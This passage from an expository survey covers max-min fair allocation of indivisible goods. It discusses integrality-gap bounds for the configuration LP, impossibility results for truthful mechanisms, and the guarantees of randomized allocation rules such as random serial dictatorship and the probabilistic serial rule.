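The configuration LP implies the opposite. The tree has one more agent than it has blocking bundles, because Ann is in it too. Each large good can account for at most one agent's worth of weight in the LP. The remaining weight, which is at least one more than the number of blocking bundles of small goods, must be on configurations of only small goods. Each of these is worth at least 4*t*. Less than *t* of that value can lie outside the tree, because otherwise the procedure could have found another plan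 there, so more than 3*t* lies inside. The LP uses no good more than once, so the small goods in the tree must be worth more than 3*t* per blocking bundle. This is a contradiction, so every agent gets at least T*/4.

The procedure always finishes, but it may take a long time. Jansen and Rohwedder list the number of bundles that block each plan, in the order the procedure made the plans. Every round makes this list smaller in dictionary order, so no list recurs. If *k* agents already have something, there are up to 2^(*k*−1) possible lists. For 50 agents, this limit is more than 500 trillion.

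### Estimating OPT without finding the allocation

Since T* is quick to compute, a planner can use a bound of 4 on the gap to conclude that OPT lies between T*/4 and T*, even if nobody can find in reasonable time an allocation that gives every agent T*/4. Annamalai, Kalaitzis and Svensson (2014), in *Combinatorial Algorithm for Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation*, note that there are very few natural problems where the optimal value can be estimated more accurately than a solution can be constructed.

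Such an estimate can be used to check somebody else's division. *Improved Integrality Gap in Max-Min Allocation* (Haxell and Szabó, 2022) gives the example of parents who suspect Santa of favouritism. The parents cannot work out the best division, but they can compute T*. The best bound now known is 3.4, so if the worst-off child got less than 5/17 of T*, or about 29 per cent, the parents can be sure that Santa could have done better.

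The best approximation factor for finding an allocation in polynomial time fell from 12.33 to 6 and then to 4, in each case plus an arbitrarily small constant. The best factor for estimating OPT fell from 4 to 3.833, 3.808, 3.534 and, in November 2026, 3.4.

### Making the exchanges fast

The exchange procedure is slow because the tree can become long and thin, with a single bundle blocking each plan, so that one free bundle at the far end changes very little. Lukáš Poláček and Ola Svensson showed that searching chains of length of order log *n* is enough. This reduced the running time to about *n*^(log *n*), which is quasi-polynomial, and kept the factor at essentially 4.

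Annamalai and colleagues reached polynomial time by building the tree in layers, each with at least a fixed fraction as many blocking bundles as all earlier layers combined. The tree therefore grows exponentially and runs out of agents after O(log *n*) layers.

To make the layers grow, the algorithm plans bundles worth much more than it guarantees each agent. In a simplified version, the guarantee is T*/36 and the planned bundles are worth 2T*/5. A plan fails only if less than T*/36 of it is free, so other agents must hold more than a third of T* in its goods. Each of their bundles is worth at most T*/18, so a layer has more than six times as many blocking bundles as plans. The algorithm also updates lazily, waiting after a few planned bundles become free until it can replace a substantial fraction of the blocking bundles in a layer at once. Each update then makes enough progress to keep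 the total number of updates polynomial.

Greedy choices weaken the guarantee, because large plans use up more of the goods that the counting argument relies on. The full version of the algorithm therefore guarantees only a factor of 6 + 2√10, about 12.33. Cheng and Mao (2018), in *Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation*, improved this to 6 with a more aggressive kind of greed. Cheng and Mao (2019), in *Restricted Max-Min Allocation*, then found that very little greed is needed. Their plans are only slightly larger than necessary, and once a bundle overlaps with the plans by more than a tiny amount, no new plan may use its goods. This keeps the layers growing and gives a factor of 4 + δ for any δ > 0, though the running time rises steeply as δ shrinks.

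Davies and colleagues reach the same factor by treating large and small goods separately. The groups of children who can all have large presents at once form a matroid, a structure in which any smaller group can gain a member from any larger one. Their algorithm uses this structure to choose which children get small presents while the rest get large ones. If a present counts as large when it is worth at least a fraction δ of OPT, the children with small presents can each get nearly (1 − δ)/3 of OPT. Setting δ to 1/4 makes the two amounts equal, so every child gets at least nearly a quarter of OPT. The guarantee also holds against a linear program with only about *n*² variables, whereas the configuration LP has exponentially many.

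### Lowering the bound on the gap

The counting argument for a factor of 4 allows 3*t* of small goods per blocking bundle. Jansen and Rohwedder observed that the total can approach 3*t* only when a plan has a single blocking bundle, and even then the two bundles together are worth at most 2*t* plus the value of their smallest good. If that good is worth at most *t*/2, the total is at most 2.5*t*. If it is worth more, each bundle contains exactly two goods, and because the bundles overlap, they contain at most three goods in total. Counting these goods by number instead of value avoids the loss. Combining the two counts gives a gap of at most 3 + 5/6, or 3.833. Cheng and Mao (2018) proved the same bound in *Integrality Gap of the Configuration LP for Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation*, and their 2019 paper improved it to 3 + 21/26, or 3.808.

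Haxell and Szabó replaced the tree with an argument from topology. They draw a graph with one point for each pair of an agent and a minimal bundle acceptable to that agent. A line joins two points if they belong to different agents and their bundles share a good. An allocation that satisfies everybody is then an independent transversal, which is a choice of one point per agent with no line between any two of the chosen points.

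To show that an independent transversal exists, the proof turns the graph into a shape. Two points are compatible if no line joins them in the graph, and a segment connects them in the shape. Three mutually compatible points span a filled triangle, and larger compatible sets span solids of higher dimension. A number η measures, roughly, the dimension of the smallest hole in the shape. It is 0 if the shape is empty, 1 if the shape is in several pieces, and 2 if the shape is in one piece but has a loop that nothing fills. An independent transversal exists if, for every group of agents, the shape formed by the group's points has an η at least as large as the number of agents in the group.

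With two agents, Ann and Ben, the condition requires the shape to be in one piece. We can then walk along segments from one of Ann's points to one of Ben's. Some segment on the way must join a point of Ann's to a point of Ben's, and those two points are compatible bundles. With more agents, a subdivided surface or solid replaces the walk.

Haxell and Szabó bound η from below by taking the graph apart. Exploding a line means removing both its endpoints and all their neighbours. By a theorem of Meshulam, for every line, either deleting it doesn't raise η or exploding it lowers η by at least 1, or both. If such steps clear the graph with ten explosions, η was at least 10 at the start. If some point ends up with no lines, η is infinite and the condition holds.

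Each explosion uses up the goods in two overlapping bundles, which are worth less than 3*t* in total. When no points are left, every configuration of small goods has less than *t* of its value in unused goods. As in the tree argument, the LP then implies that the used goods are worth a lot, so there must have been many explosions. In general, if no explosion uses up goods worth more than *c* · *t*, the method bounds the gap by *c* + 1, so 3*t* gives the familiar bound of 4.

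The aim is therefore to find explosions that use up fewer goods. Haxell and Szabó first perform sequences that use up at most 2*t* per explosion. When these run out, they look for three explosions that together use up only seven goods, then for two that together use up five. They accept explosions that use up as many as 3*t* only after these options run out. Comparing the totals at several stages gives a gap of at most 53/15, which is just under 3.534.

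Boehmer and Huang stop before the last explosions, which use up the most value. By then every remaining bundle consists of exactly two goods, so the bundles can be treated as edges of a graph whose vertices are the goods. A theorem of Aharoni, Berger and Meshulam then gives a lower bound on η without further explosions. Each explosion performed uses up at most 2.5*t* of value, which gives a gap of at most 3.5, and a finer count at two stages lowers this to 3.4. The proof is also simpler than the one it improves on.

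Neither topological proof comes with a fast algorithm. Haxell and Szabó's argument gives a procedure for finding the allocation, but its running time depends on the number of pieces in the subdivided solid, for which they have no good bound. They think that even a quasi-polynomial algorithm with some constant factor would need new ideas. The tree argument also once lacked a fast algorithm, and it took about a decade to develop a polynomial one with nearly the same factor. The true gap is between 2 and 3.4. For submodular valuations, where extra goods add less and less, no one knows whether the gap is bounded by a constant.

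### When all agents want everything, and when goods come in two sizes

If every agent wants every good, all the agents have the same valuation, so Woeginger's algorithms can get arbitrarily close to OPT. The configuration LP can still overestimate OPT slightly in this case, and Boehmer and Huang report that its gap is between 1 + 1/72 and 1.5.

Most of the difficulty remains when every good is worth either 1 or some smaller amount ε. Chan and colleagues proved that the gap in this case is at most 3. The tree argument improves because all the small goods have the same value, so a minimal bundle contains exactly the number needed to reach the target and can no longer be worth nearly 2*t*. Each blocking bundle therefore accounts for about 2*t* of small goods in the tree instead of 3*t*.

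Their polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed a factor of 9, which general algorithms have since improved to 4. Their quasi-polynomial algorithm guarantees 3 + 4ε, which is still better than 4 when the small goods are worth less than a quarter of the large ones. If the small goods are worth more than half as much as the large ones, a planner can ignore the difference and maximise the number of goods the worst-off agent gets, losing a factor of less than 2.

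Haxell and Szabó's method brings the gap for two sizes below 3 unless a small good is worth exactly a third or a sixth of T*. As the small goods become tiny, the bound falls below 2.479. In the case of a third, suppose the configuration LP can give every agent either one large good worth 1 or three small goods worth 1/3 each. Can a planner always give every agent one large good or at least two small ones? Haxell and Szabó would like to see an instance where this is impossible, since its gap would be 3.

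### When no planner sees all the wishes

*Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* treats every child and every present as a computer in a network, with a link between each child and each present that child wants. In each round, every computer can send one short message along each of its links. Let *n* be the number of computers and D the greatest distance between any two of them, counted in links. The paper's algorithm comes within a factor of order log *n* / log log *n* of OPT in about √*n* + D rounds. No algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor in substantially fewer rounds.

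A chain of children shows why distance matters. Each pair of neighbours wants the one present between them, and there is one more present at either the left or the right end of the chain. For every child to get a present, each must take the one on her left if the extra present is at the left end, and the one on her right otherwise. A child in the middle cannot know which to take until a message arrives from one of the ends, and a wrong choice leaves somebody with nothing.

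Ordinary matching aims to serve as many children as possible, so leaving one child in a thousand without a present lowers the total by only a tenth of a per cent. Distributed algorithms find good approximations for this problem in far fewer rounds. They rely on the fact that a matching is nearly optimal if no short chain of exchanges can improve it. Under egalitarian welfare, however, an allocation that no short chain can improve may still be arbitrarily bad.

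The configuration LP doesn't fit the network, so the algorithm starts from the smaller linear program of Davies and colleagues. It then rounds the fractions by removing cycles, much as Bezáková and Dani did. Removing one cycle at a time could take more rounds than sending the whole problem to a single computer, so the algorithm finds many short, non-overlapping cycles and removes them all at once.

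## Why deterministic truthful mechanisms guarantee nothing

The algorithms described so far are given the agents' true values. When only the agents know those values and nobody can pay or be paid, a deterministic mechanism must give them a reason to report honestly through the allocation alone. No deterministic truthful mechanism without payments guarantees any positive fraction of OPT, even for two agents and two goods. That case has only four possible allocations, so the failure comes from the truthfulness requirement and not from computational difficulty.

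### Two agents who want the same good

Suppose that both agents value good *a* at 1 and good *b* at less than 1. A flexible agent values *b* at 1 − δ and a single-minded agent values it at δ, where δ is between 0 and 1/2. When there is one agent of each kind, the best allocation gives *a* to the single-minded agent, and OPT is 1 − δ. The opposite allocation leaves the single-minded agent with δ, which is a fraction δ/(1 − δ) of OPT, or 1/99 if δ is 0.01.

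Suppose some truthful deterministic mechanism always achieves more than δ/(1 − δ) of OPT. Following it through three sets of reports, changing one agent's report at a time, leads to a contradiction.

| | Agent 1's values for *a*, *b* | Agent 2's values for *a*, *b* | Who must get *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 − δ | 1, δ | agent 2, to beat δ/(1 − δ) |
| Second | 1, δ | 1, δ | agent 2, or agent 1 would have lied |
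| Third | 1, δ | 1, 1 − δ | agent 1, to beat δ/(1 − δ); agent 2, or she would lie |

In the first case agent 1 is flexible and gets *b*. If she claimed to be single-minded, the reports would match the second case. She would make that claim if it got her *a*, so a truthful mechanism can't give her *a* in the second case. OPT is δ in that case, which is positive, so the mechanism must give each agent something. Agent 1 therefore gets *b* and agent 2 gets *a*.

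Only agent 2's report changes between the second and third cases, from single-minded to flexible. If a flexible agent 2 received *b*, she could claim to be single-minded and get *a*. So she must get *a* in the third case too. But that leaves agent 1, now the only single-minded agent, with at most δ when OPT is 1 − δ. This contradicts the assumption, so no truthful deterministic mechanism has an approximation ratio above δ/(1 − δ). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the ratio is 0.

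Choosing well would require accurate information about how much each agent minds getting *b*. But an agent who prefers *a* will report whatever strength of preference gets her *a*, and without payments the mechanism cannot charge her for exaggerating.

Normalising the values doesn't help, because the proof uses truthfulness only to compare *a* with *b* for the same agent, and rescaling her values doesn't change that comparison. Dividing each agent's values by their sum changes only the fraction, which becomes δ(2 − δ)/(1 − δ²), or roughly 2δ when δ is small. For example, suppose the flexible agent values the goods at 51 and 49 and the single-minded agent values them at 99 and 1, so that both totals are 100. The same three steps then show that no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/49 of OPT.

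The impossibility result for egalitarian welfare also holds with more than two agents and for mechanisms that may leave goods unallocated. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, warn that two-agent impossibility results do not automatically extend to these cases, because discarding a good can make a division fairer. Here the extension is easy. For each additional agent, we can add a good that only she values. Any mechanism with a positive ratio must give her that good and must give agents 1 and 2 one of *a* and *b* each. There is then nothing useful to discard, so the three steps still work unchanged.

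The instance requires a large difference in intensity. If neither agent values *a* more than *k* times as much as *b*, any rule that gives each agent one of the two goods achieves at least 1/*k* of OPT.

The proof with three sets of reports compares the mechanism with allocations that keep each good whole, so the loss it finds is due to private information alone. The earlier example, in which every agent wants the same single good, is often used in place of this proof, but it doesn't use truthfulness and gives a ratio of 0 only against the fractional optimum.

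### Lotteries judged after the draw

Randomising doesn't help if every allocation the mechanism can draw must reach a fixed fraction of OPT. Suppose a mechanism is truthful in expectation, the weaker of the two standards for lotteries, and guarantees more than δ/(1 − δ) of OPT in every draw. In the first case above, every draw must give *a* to agent 2, so the result is certain. In the third case, every draw must give *a* to agent 1.

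In the second case the mechanism may randomise. Let *p* be the probability that agent 1 gets *a* there. Every draw must still give each agent one good, since OPT is positive. A flexible agent 1 who tells the truth gets *b*, worth 1 − δ. If she claims to be single-minded, she expects

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − δ) = 1 − δ + *p*δ,

so the lie pays unless *p* is 0. A flexible agent 2 faces the mirror image of this choice in the third case and gains from lying unless 1 − *p* is 0. Both conditions cannot hold, and the ex post ratio is at most δ/(1 − δ), exactly as for deterministic mechanisms.

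The difficulty disappears when outcomes are judged by expected value. Tossing a coin for *a* and giving *b* to the loser is truthful because it ignores the reports. In expectation, the flexible agent gets 1 − δ/2 and the single-minded agent gets (1 + δ)/2, which is more than half of OPT. The proof depended on the mechanism giving *a* to one agent for certain and then to the other for certain, which a coin toss never does. For *n* agents, a similar lottery guarantees 1/*n* of OPT in expectation.

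Ex post guarantees are possible against a less demanding benchmark, the maximin share. Babaioff and colleagues construct a mechanism, truthful in expectation, in which every random draw gives each agent at least 1/(H + 2) of her maximin share, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1). With two agents the fraction is 1/3. The single-minded agent's maximin share is only δ, so she gets all of it even if she receives only *b*.

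### Adding payments

The earliest results concerned the exact optimum. *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (Sun and Chen, 2024) credits Bezáková and Dani (2005) with showing that no truthful mechanism for two agents can always maximise the value of the worse-off one. Their result left open whether a truthful mechanism could come close to that maximum.

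In *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, the full version of a 2007 paper, Mu'alem and Schapira (2018) proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees any positive fraction of OPT, even for two agents with additive valuations and two goods. This holds even if the mechanism may charge or pay the agents, so it also holds for mechanisms without money, where all payments are zero.

Their proof assumes a mechanism that is always within some factor *c* of OPT and finds two valuations of agent 2 that defeat it. For *c* = 10, their formulas give numbers like these, with agent 1's valuation fixed at 2 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*:

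| Agent 2's valuation | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Smallest value if agent 1 gets *a* | Smallest value if agent 1 gets *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.999 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.1 |
| Altered | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

With the original valuation, giving *a* to agent 1 and *b* to agent 2 is just over ten times better than the alternative, so the mechanism must do it. With the altered valuation, giving *a* to agent 2 is about eleven times better, so the mechanism must switch.

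No payments can keep agent 2 truthful under this switch. While agent 1's report stays fixed, agent 2's payment can depend only on the bundle she gets, because otherwise she would choose the report that gets her the same bundle for less. Let *s* be the extra amount she pays for getting *a* instead of *b*. With the original valuation, she gets *b* but values *a* 2.998 more, so *s* must be at least 2.998 to keep her from misreporting. With the altered valuation, she gets *a* but values it only 0.091 more than *b*, so *s* can be at most 0.091.

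The general form of this condition is weak monotonicity. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, state it for a change in a single agent's valuation. If the change moves the outcome from *x* to *y*, the amount by which the agent prefers *y* to *x* must be at least as large under the new valuation as under the old one. The payments cancel, as they do in the example when the two limits on *s* are compared. For an arbitrary factor *c*, one case of Mu'alem and Schapira's valuations requires a surcharge of almost 3, while the other allows only 1/*c* − 1/*c*² plus a tiny amount, which is never much more than 1/4.

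The egalitarian planner wants to give agent 2 the better good precisely when her values for the goods become small, because she is then in danger of being the worst-off. Prices instead steer a good towards whoever would pay more for it. Bikhchandani and colleagues had already used weak monotonicity to show that truthful mechanisms with payments cannot always maximise the smallest value, even in a very restricted kind of auction. Mu'alem and Schapira chose values for which this conflict makes the loss unbounded.

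Agent 2's total value falls from 5 to 0.109 in the example, but if totals are normalised, the theorem fails for two agents and two goods. Suppose that both totals are 100 and a mechanism auctions the right to have *a* instead of *b*, charging the winner the loser's bid. Honest bidding is optimal. The agent who puts the larger share of her value on *a* wins, and giving her *a* also maximises the smaller of the two values. In the example with values of 51 and 49 against 99 and 1, the bids are 2 and 98, so the second agent gets *a* and pays 2. The mechanism reaches OPT, whereas without payments no truthful rule could guarantee more than 1/49 on instances of this kind.

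The impossibility returns if we equalise the totals as before, by adding a third agent who wants only a new good *c*. Agents 1 and 2 still have to divide *a* and *b* between them, and the same two limits on the surcharge contradict each other.

With chores, by contrast, each agent bears a cost and the aim is to keep the largest cost small. Mu'alem and Schapira point out that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which is truthful and uses payments, always comes within a factor of *n* of the optimum. It minimises the total cost, and the largest cost is never more than the total. The minimum total is at most *n* times the smallest achievable largest cost. Maximising the total value of goods gives no such guarantee, since the total can be high even when one agent gets nothing.

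### Every good has an owner

The proofs so far show that every truthful mechanism fails on some input, but they don't describe the mechanisms. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2018) describes every deterministic truthful mechanism for two agents with additive valuations when all the goods must be handed out. Each consists of a picking part and an exchange part, either of which may be empty.

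In the picking part, the mechanism sets aside some goods and offers agent 1 a fixed list of bundles of them. She takes the bundle she likes best, and agent 2 gets the rest of those goods. Agent 2 chooses from another set of goods in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, which has six goods, agent 1 chooses {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {4}, and agent 2 chooses {5} or {6}. The lists don't depend on the reports, so neither agent can improve her options by lying.

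In the exchange part, each agent starts with a fixed endowment, and the mechanism considers a fixed list of swaps. It carries out a swap that benefits both agents and rejects one that would hurt either. Suppose that agent 1 starts with goods 1, 2 and 3, agent 2 starts with goods 4 and 5, and the only permitted swap is goods 2 and 3 for good 4:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
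| Agent 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Agent 1 gives up 5 and gains 7, and agent 2 gives up 4 and gains 7, so the swap raises their values from 11 each to 13 and 14. No two swaps on the list can share a good, because the agents could then disagree about which swap was better, and each could misreport to block the one she liked less.

With two agents and two goods, a deterministic truthful mechanism either lets one agent pick a good and gives the remaining one to the other agent, gives each agent one good and may let them swap, or gives both goods to one agent. When both agents prefer *a*, each of these rules determines in advance who gets it, regardless of how strongly the other agent wants it. A picker takes *a*, and an agent who starts with *a* refuses to swap it.

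Amanatidis and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of goods, using the notion of control. An agent strongly desires a set of goods if she values each good in it more than everything outside it combined. She controls the set if she gets all of it whenever she strongly desires it. In their Control Lemma, they show that if both agents strongly desire a set in some instance and agent 1 gets it, then she controls that set and all its subsets.

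The proof for the set itself again changes one report at a time. Suppose agent 2 reports something else. If this got her any good from the set, she would have gained by making that report in the original instance, where she got none of those goods and valued any one of them more than everything else. Truthfulness rules this out, so agent 1 keeps the whole set. Now let agent 1's valuation change to any other under which she strongly desires the set. If she did not get all of it, reporting her original valuation would get it for her, and she would gain because the missing good is worth more to her than everything she could lose outside the set.

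Say that an agent strongly desires a good if she values it more than all the others together. Applied to a single good, the lemma shows that each good has exactly one controller, the agent who gets it when both strongly desire it. The mechanism therefore does badly on some instance, however many goods there are. With ten goods, suppose agent 1 controls the first and values it at 10, agent 2 values it at 1,000, and both value each of the other nine at 1. Agent 1 strongly desires the first good, since 10 is more than 9, so she gets it. Agent 2 then gets at most 9 out of a total of 1,009, less than one per cent. If agent 2 had the first good and agent 1 the other nine, agent 1 would have 9/19 of her total, about 47 per cent, and agent 2 almost all of hers. Raising agent 2's value for the first good makes the ratio of the first allocation's smallest share to the second's as small as one likes.

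In this instance, the loss is only in shares. In raw units, no allocation gives a higher minimum than agent 2's 9 points. If agent 2 instead values the first good at 10 and each of the others at a small δ, there is a loss in raw units too, because she ends with at most 9δ when OPT is 9.

Control of single goods weakens guarantees based on maximin shares much less. A truthful rule can still guarantee each agent a positive fraction of their maximin share, but this fraction shrinks as the number of goods grows.

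### More agents and typical instances

No comparable description exists for three or more agents. Amanatidis and colleagues found truthful mechanisms with a much richer structure, in which one agent's choice can determine the rules under which the others divide what remains. Babaioff and Manaker Morag obtained a full description by adding two conditions. A mechanism is neutral if renaming the goods changes nothing except the names, and non-bossy if no agent can change what others get without changing her own bundle. When agents are never indifferent between two bundles, the truthful mechanisms that meet both conditions are exactly the serial-quota mechanisms, in which agents choose in a fixed order and each takes up to a fixed number of goods. This holds even if the mechanism may leave goods unallocated.

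No choice of quotas suits every instance. In Babaioff and Manaker Morag's example, five agents share 1,000 goods, and the last to choose wants only five of them. If the first four agents can take five or more goods in total, they might take all five that the last agent wants. The only quotas that guarantee her one of those goods and still give every other agent something are one good for each of the first four and 996 for her. But if all the goods are identical, these quotas give four agents one good each, when everyone could have had 200.

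Some truthful mechanisms don't satisfy both extra conditions. For instance, letting the first agent choose everyone's bundles is truthful and neutral but bossy. The impossibility still applies to these mechanisms, because the proof with two contested goods uses neither condition. With more agents, the requirement that nobody ends up with nothing fixes the additional agents' bundles, so it doesn't matter whether one agent could have influenced another's.

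These results all concern the worst case, and a mechanism that has to perform well only on typical instances can do much better. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (Halpern, 2026) studies goods whose values are drawn at random from a distribution. For two agents and any distribution, some truthful mechanism without payments produces an envy-free allocation with high probability and achieves about 85 per cent of the highest possible total value in expectation. For *n* agents, a truthful mechanism can be envy-free with high probability and achieve half of that total. Since an envy-free division of all the goods reaches at least OPT/*n*, such a mechanism will rarely leave anyone with almost nothing under these distributions.

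## Randomised mechanisms that guarantee 1/n

No deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees any positive fraction of OPT, but several simple lotteries guarantee 1/*n* of it in expectation. The equal lottery gives every agent the same chance at every good. In random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, the agents choose goods in a random order. In the probabilistic serial rule, the agents "eat" the goods at equal speed, and the fraction of a good that an agent eats becomes her probability of receiving it. The equal lottery and random serial dictatorship are truthful, while under the probabilistic serial rule an agent can gain by lying, but only by a limited amount.

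### One example, three lotteries

Fay, Gus and Hana are dividing a desk, a lamp and a chair. Each spreads 100 points over the three goods:

| | Desk | Lamp | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Gus | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Hana | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The rankings, but not the numbers, come from *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001), which introduced the probabilistic serial rule. A planner who knew the values and could split the goods would give Hana the chair and about a sixth of the desk, Gus about ten elevenths of the lamp, and Fay the rest. Each would have 49.97, and no lottery gives the worst-off agent a higher expected value. With whole goods, OPT is 40, because Hana gets only the chair.

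Under the equal lottery, each agent has a one in three chance at each good and an expected value of 33.3.

Random serial dictatorship picks one of six equally likely orders. In the three orders where Fay chooses before Hana, Fay gets the desk, Gus the lamp and Hana the chair. In the other three, Hana gets the desk, whichever of Fay and Gus chooses earlier gets the lamp, and the other gets the chair. Gus gets the lamp in two of these orders and Fay in one.

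Under the probabilistic serial rule, each good has size 1, and each agent eats one unit per hour, always from her favourite remaining good. Fay and Hana start on the desk and finish it after half an hour, while Gus eats half of the lamp. Fay then joins Gus on the lamp, and each eats a quarter of it, finishing it at three quarters of an hour. Meanwhile Hana eats a quarter of the chair, and all three then split the rest equally. Fay ends with half of the desk and a quarter each of the lamp and the chair, Gus with three quarters of the lamp and a quarter of the chair, and Hana with half of the desk and half of the chair.

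When there are as many goods as agents and each agent's fractions add up to 1, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem says that some lottery over allocations of one good each produces those fractions. Here, random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule draw from the same three allocations and differ only in the odds:

| Fay, Gus and Hana get | Values | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial |
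|---|---|---|---|
| desk, lamp, chair | 55, 55, 40 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| chair, lamp, desk | 0, 55, 60 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| lamp, chair, desk | 45, 0, 60 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The expected values follow:

| Rule | Fay | Gus | Hana | Smallest value as a fraction of the fractional optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.67 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 35 | 45.8 | 50 | 0.70 |
| Probabilistic serial | 38.75 | 41.25 | 50 | 0.78 |
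| Fractional optimum | 49.97 | 49.97 | 49.97 | 1 |

The probabilistic serial rule does best because it divides the risk of getting the chair evenly between Fay and Gus, whereas random serial dictatorship puts most of it on Fay. All three rules use Hana's 60 points for the desk and 40 for the chair only to rank the two items. The planner also uses the amounts, and gives her much less of the desk.

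### Who can gain by lying

The equal lottery is truthful because it ignores the reports. Random serial dictatorship, the random picking order mentioned earlier, is universally truthful. It remains truthful when there are more goods than agents, as long as each agent takes all her goods in one turn, as in the version that Aziz and colleagues study.

If the agents instead take one good at a time over several rounds, the mechanism is no longer truthful, even if the order is random. Suppose that agent 1 values four goods *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at 10, 9, 1 and 0, and agent 2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. When agent 1 goes first and is honest, she gets *a* and *c*, worth 11. If she claims to like *b* best, she gets *b* first and can still take *a* in the next round, worth 19 in total. When she goes second, the lie changes nothing.

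The probabilistic serial rule has a similar weakness. If Gus claims to prefer the desk, all three agents eat it first and get a third each. He then shares the lamp with Fay and ends with half of it, so his expected value is 45/3 + 55/2 = 42.5 instead of 41.25. The lie also raises Fay's value to 40.8 and lowers Hana's, so the worst-off agent is better off than under honest reports.

Gus's lie lowers his chance of getting the lamp, his favourite, from 3/4 to 1/2, and raises his chance of getting either the lamp or the desk from 3/4 to 5/6. With the chair worth nothing to him, the lie helps him only if he values the desk at more than three quarters of the lamp's value. Under Bogomolnaia and Moulin's rule, when each agent is to receive one good, no lie gives an agent a lottery that is better for her under every set of values consistent with her ranking. Aziz (2014), in *Random assignment with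 multi-unit demands*, calls this weak strategyproofness and contrasts it with random serial dictatorship and the equal lottery, where honesty is best whatever the values behind the ranking.

Even the weak property fails when there are more goods than agents. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, give an example in which agent 1 ranks three goods *a*, *b*, *c* and agent 2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Honest reports give agent 1 all of *a* and half of *c*. If she puts *b* first, the two agents eat half of it each, and then she eats *a* while agent 2 eats *c*. She gets all of *a* and half of *b*, which she prefers under any values consistent with her ranking.

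Aziz restores weak strategyproofness with a variant in which each agent eats several goods at once, as many as she is due to receive. Some draws, however, leave two agents who would both gain from a swap. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because Aziz also proves that when each agent receives more than one good, no rule that treats agents alike and goods alike can be weakly strategyproof and also always produce a lottery that cannot be improved for some agents without harming others, whatever values lie behind their rankings.

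Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that when there are at least as many agents as goods, lying can't give an agent more than 3/2 times the expected value she gets by telling the truth. Li and colleagues find the exact limit for *n* agents and any number of goods, 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 3/2 for two agents and approaches 2 as *n* grows. Typical gains are much smaller. Wang and colleagues drew random rankings for 8 to 20 agents and as many goods, with 10,000 instances per setting, and let one agent who cared about two to six of the goods try reporting them in every order. Even when she knew everyone else's report, her best lie raised her value by only 2 to 6 per cent on average.

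A different defect of random serial dictatorship is that one agent can envy another. Fay expects 35 points from her own lottery, but she values Gus's at 5/6 × 45 = 37.5, so she envies him. She could not have got his lottery by submitting his ranking, because two agents would then have wanted the lamp from the start, and her chance of getting it would have been lower than his is now. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* that when each agent receives one good, an agent never values another's lottery at more than √2 times her own, and that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to √2.

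The probabilistic serial rule is envy-free in expectation, so choosing between the two rules partly means choosing between truthfulness and freedom from envy. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that a truthful rule that treats agents with the same ranking equally must sometimes give agents odds that could be improved for everyone.

### Why each rule guarantees 1/n

All three rules are proportional in expectation, so each guarantees 1/*n* of the optimum. The equal lottery is proportional because it gives every agent 1/*n* of each good.

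For random serial dictatorship, suppose there are *cn* goods and each agent takes *c* of them in her turn. (If the number of goods isn't a multiple of *n*, one can add worthless goods until it is.) When an agent chooses in position *k*, the others have already taken (*k* − 1)*c* goods. At worst these are her favourites, so she gets at least the value of the next *c* goods in her ranking. As *k* runs from 1 to *n*, these blocks of *c* goods cover her whole ranking. Each position has probability 1/*n*, so her expected value is at least 1/*n* of her value for all the goods.

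The argument for the probabilistic serial rule instead divides time into intervals of length 1/*n*. The *n* agents together eat *n* goods per hour, so before time *k*/*n* they have eaten less than *k* goods in total. Part of at least one of an agent's *k* favourite goods therefore remains, and she is eating something at least as good as the *k*th good on her list. Between times (*k* − 1)/*n* and *k*/*n* she gains at least 1/*n* of her value for that good. Summing over all the goods gives her at least 1/*n* of her total value.

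Neither proof uses the other agents' values, so an honest agent gets at least 1/*n* of her total value whatever the others report. This makes the probabilistic serial rule's lack of truthfulness less serious for the worst-off agent than it might seem. An agent who gains by lying still gets more than 1/*n*, and an agent can fall below 1/*n* only if she lies and ends up worse off than if she had been honest.

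The proofs also show that random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule give every agent at least as much expected value as the equal lottery does, so one might expect them to have a better worst-case ratio.

### Why none of them does better

Random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule can lose their advantage over the equal lottery when everybody ranks the same good first. Suppose ten agents each have 100 points. Agent 1 wants only a violin. Each of the other nine values the violin at 51 and a good of her own, which nobody else wants, at 49. Under random serial dictatorship, whoever goes first takes the violin, and agent 1 goes first with probability 1/10. Under the probabilistic serial rule, all ten start on the violin and each gets a tenth of it. The equal lottery also gives agent 1 a tenth, so she expects 10 points under all three.

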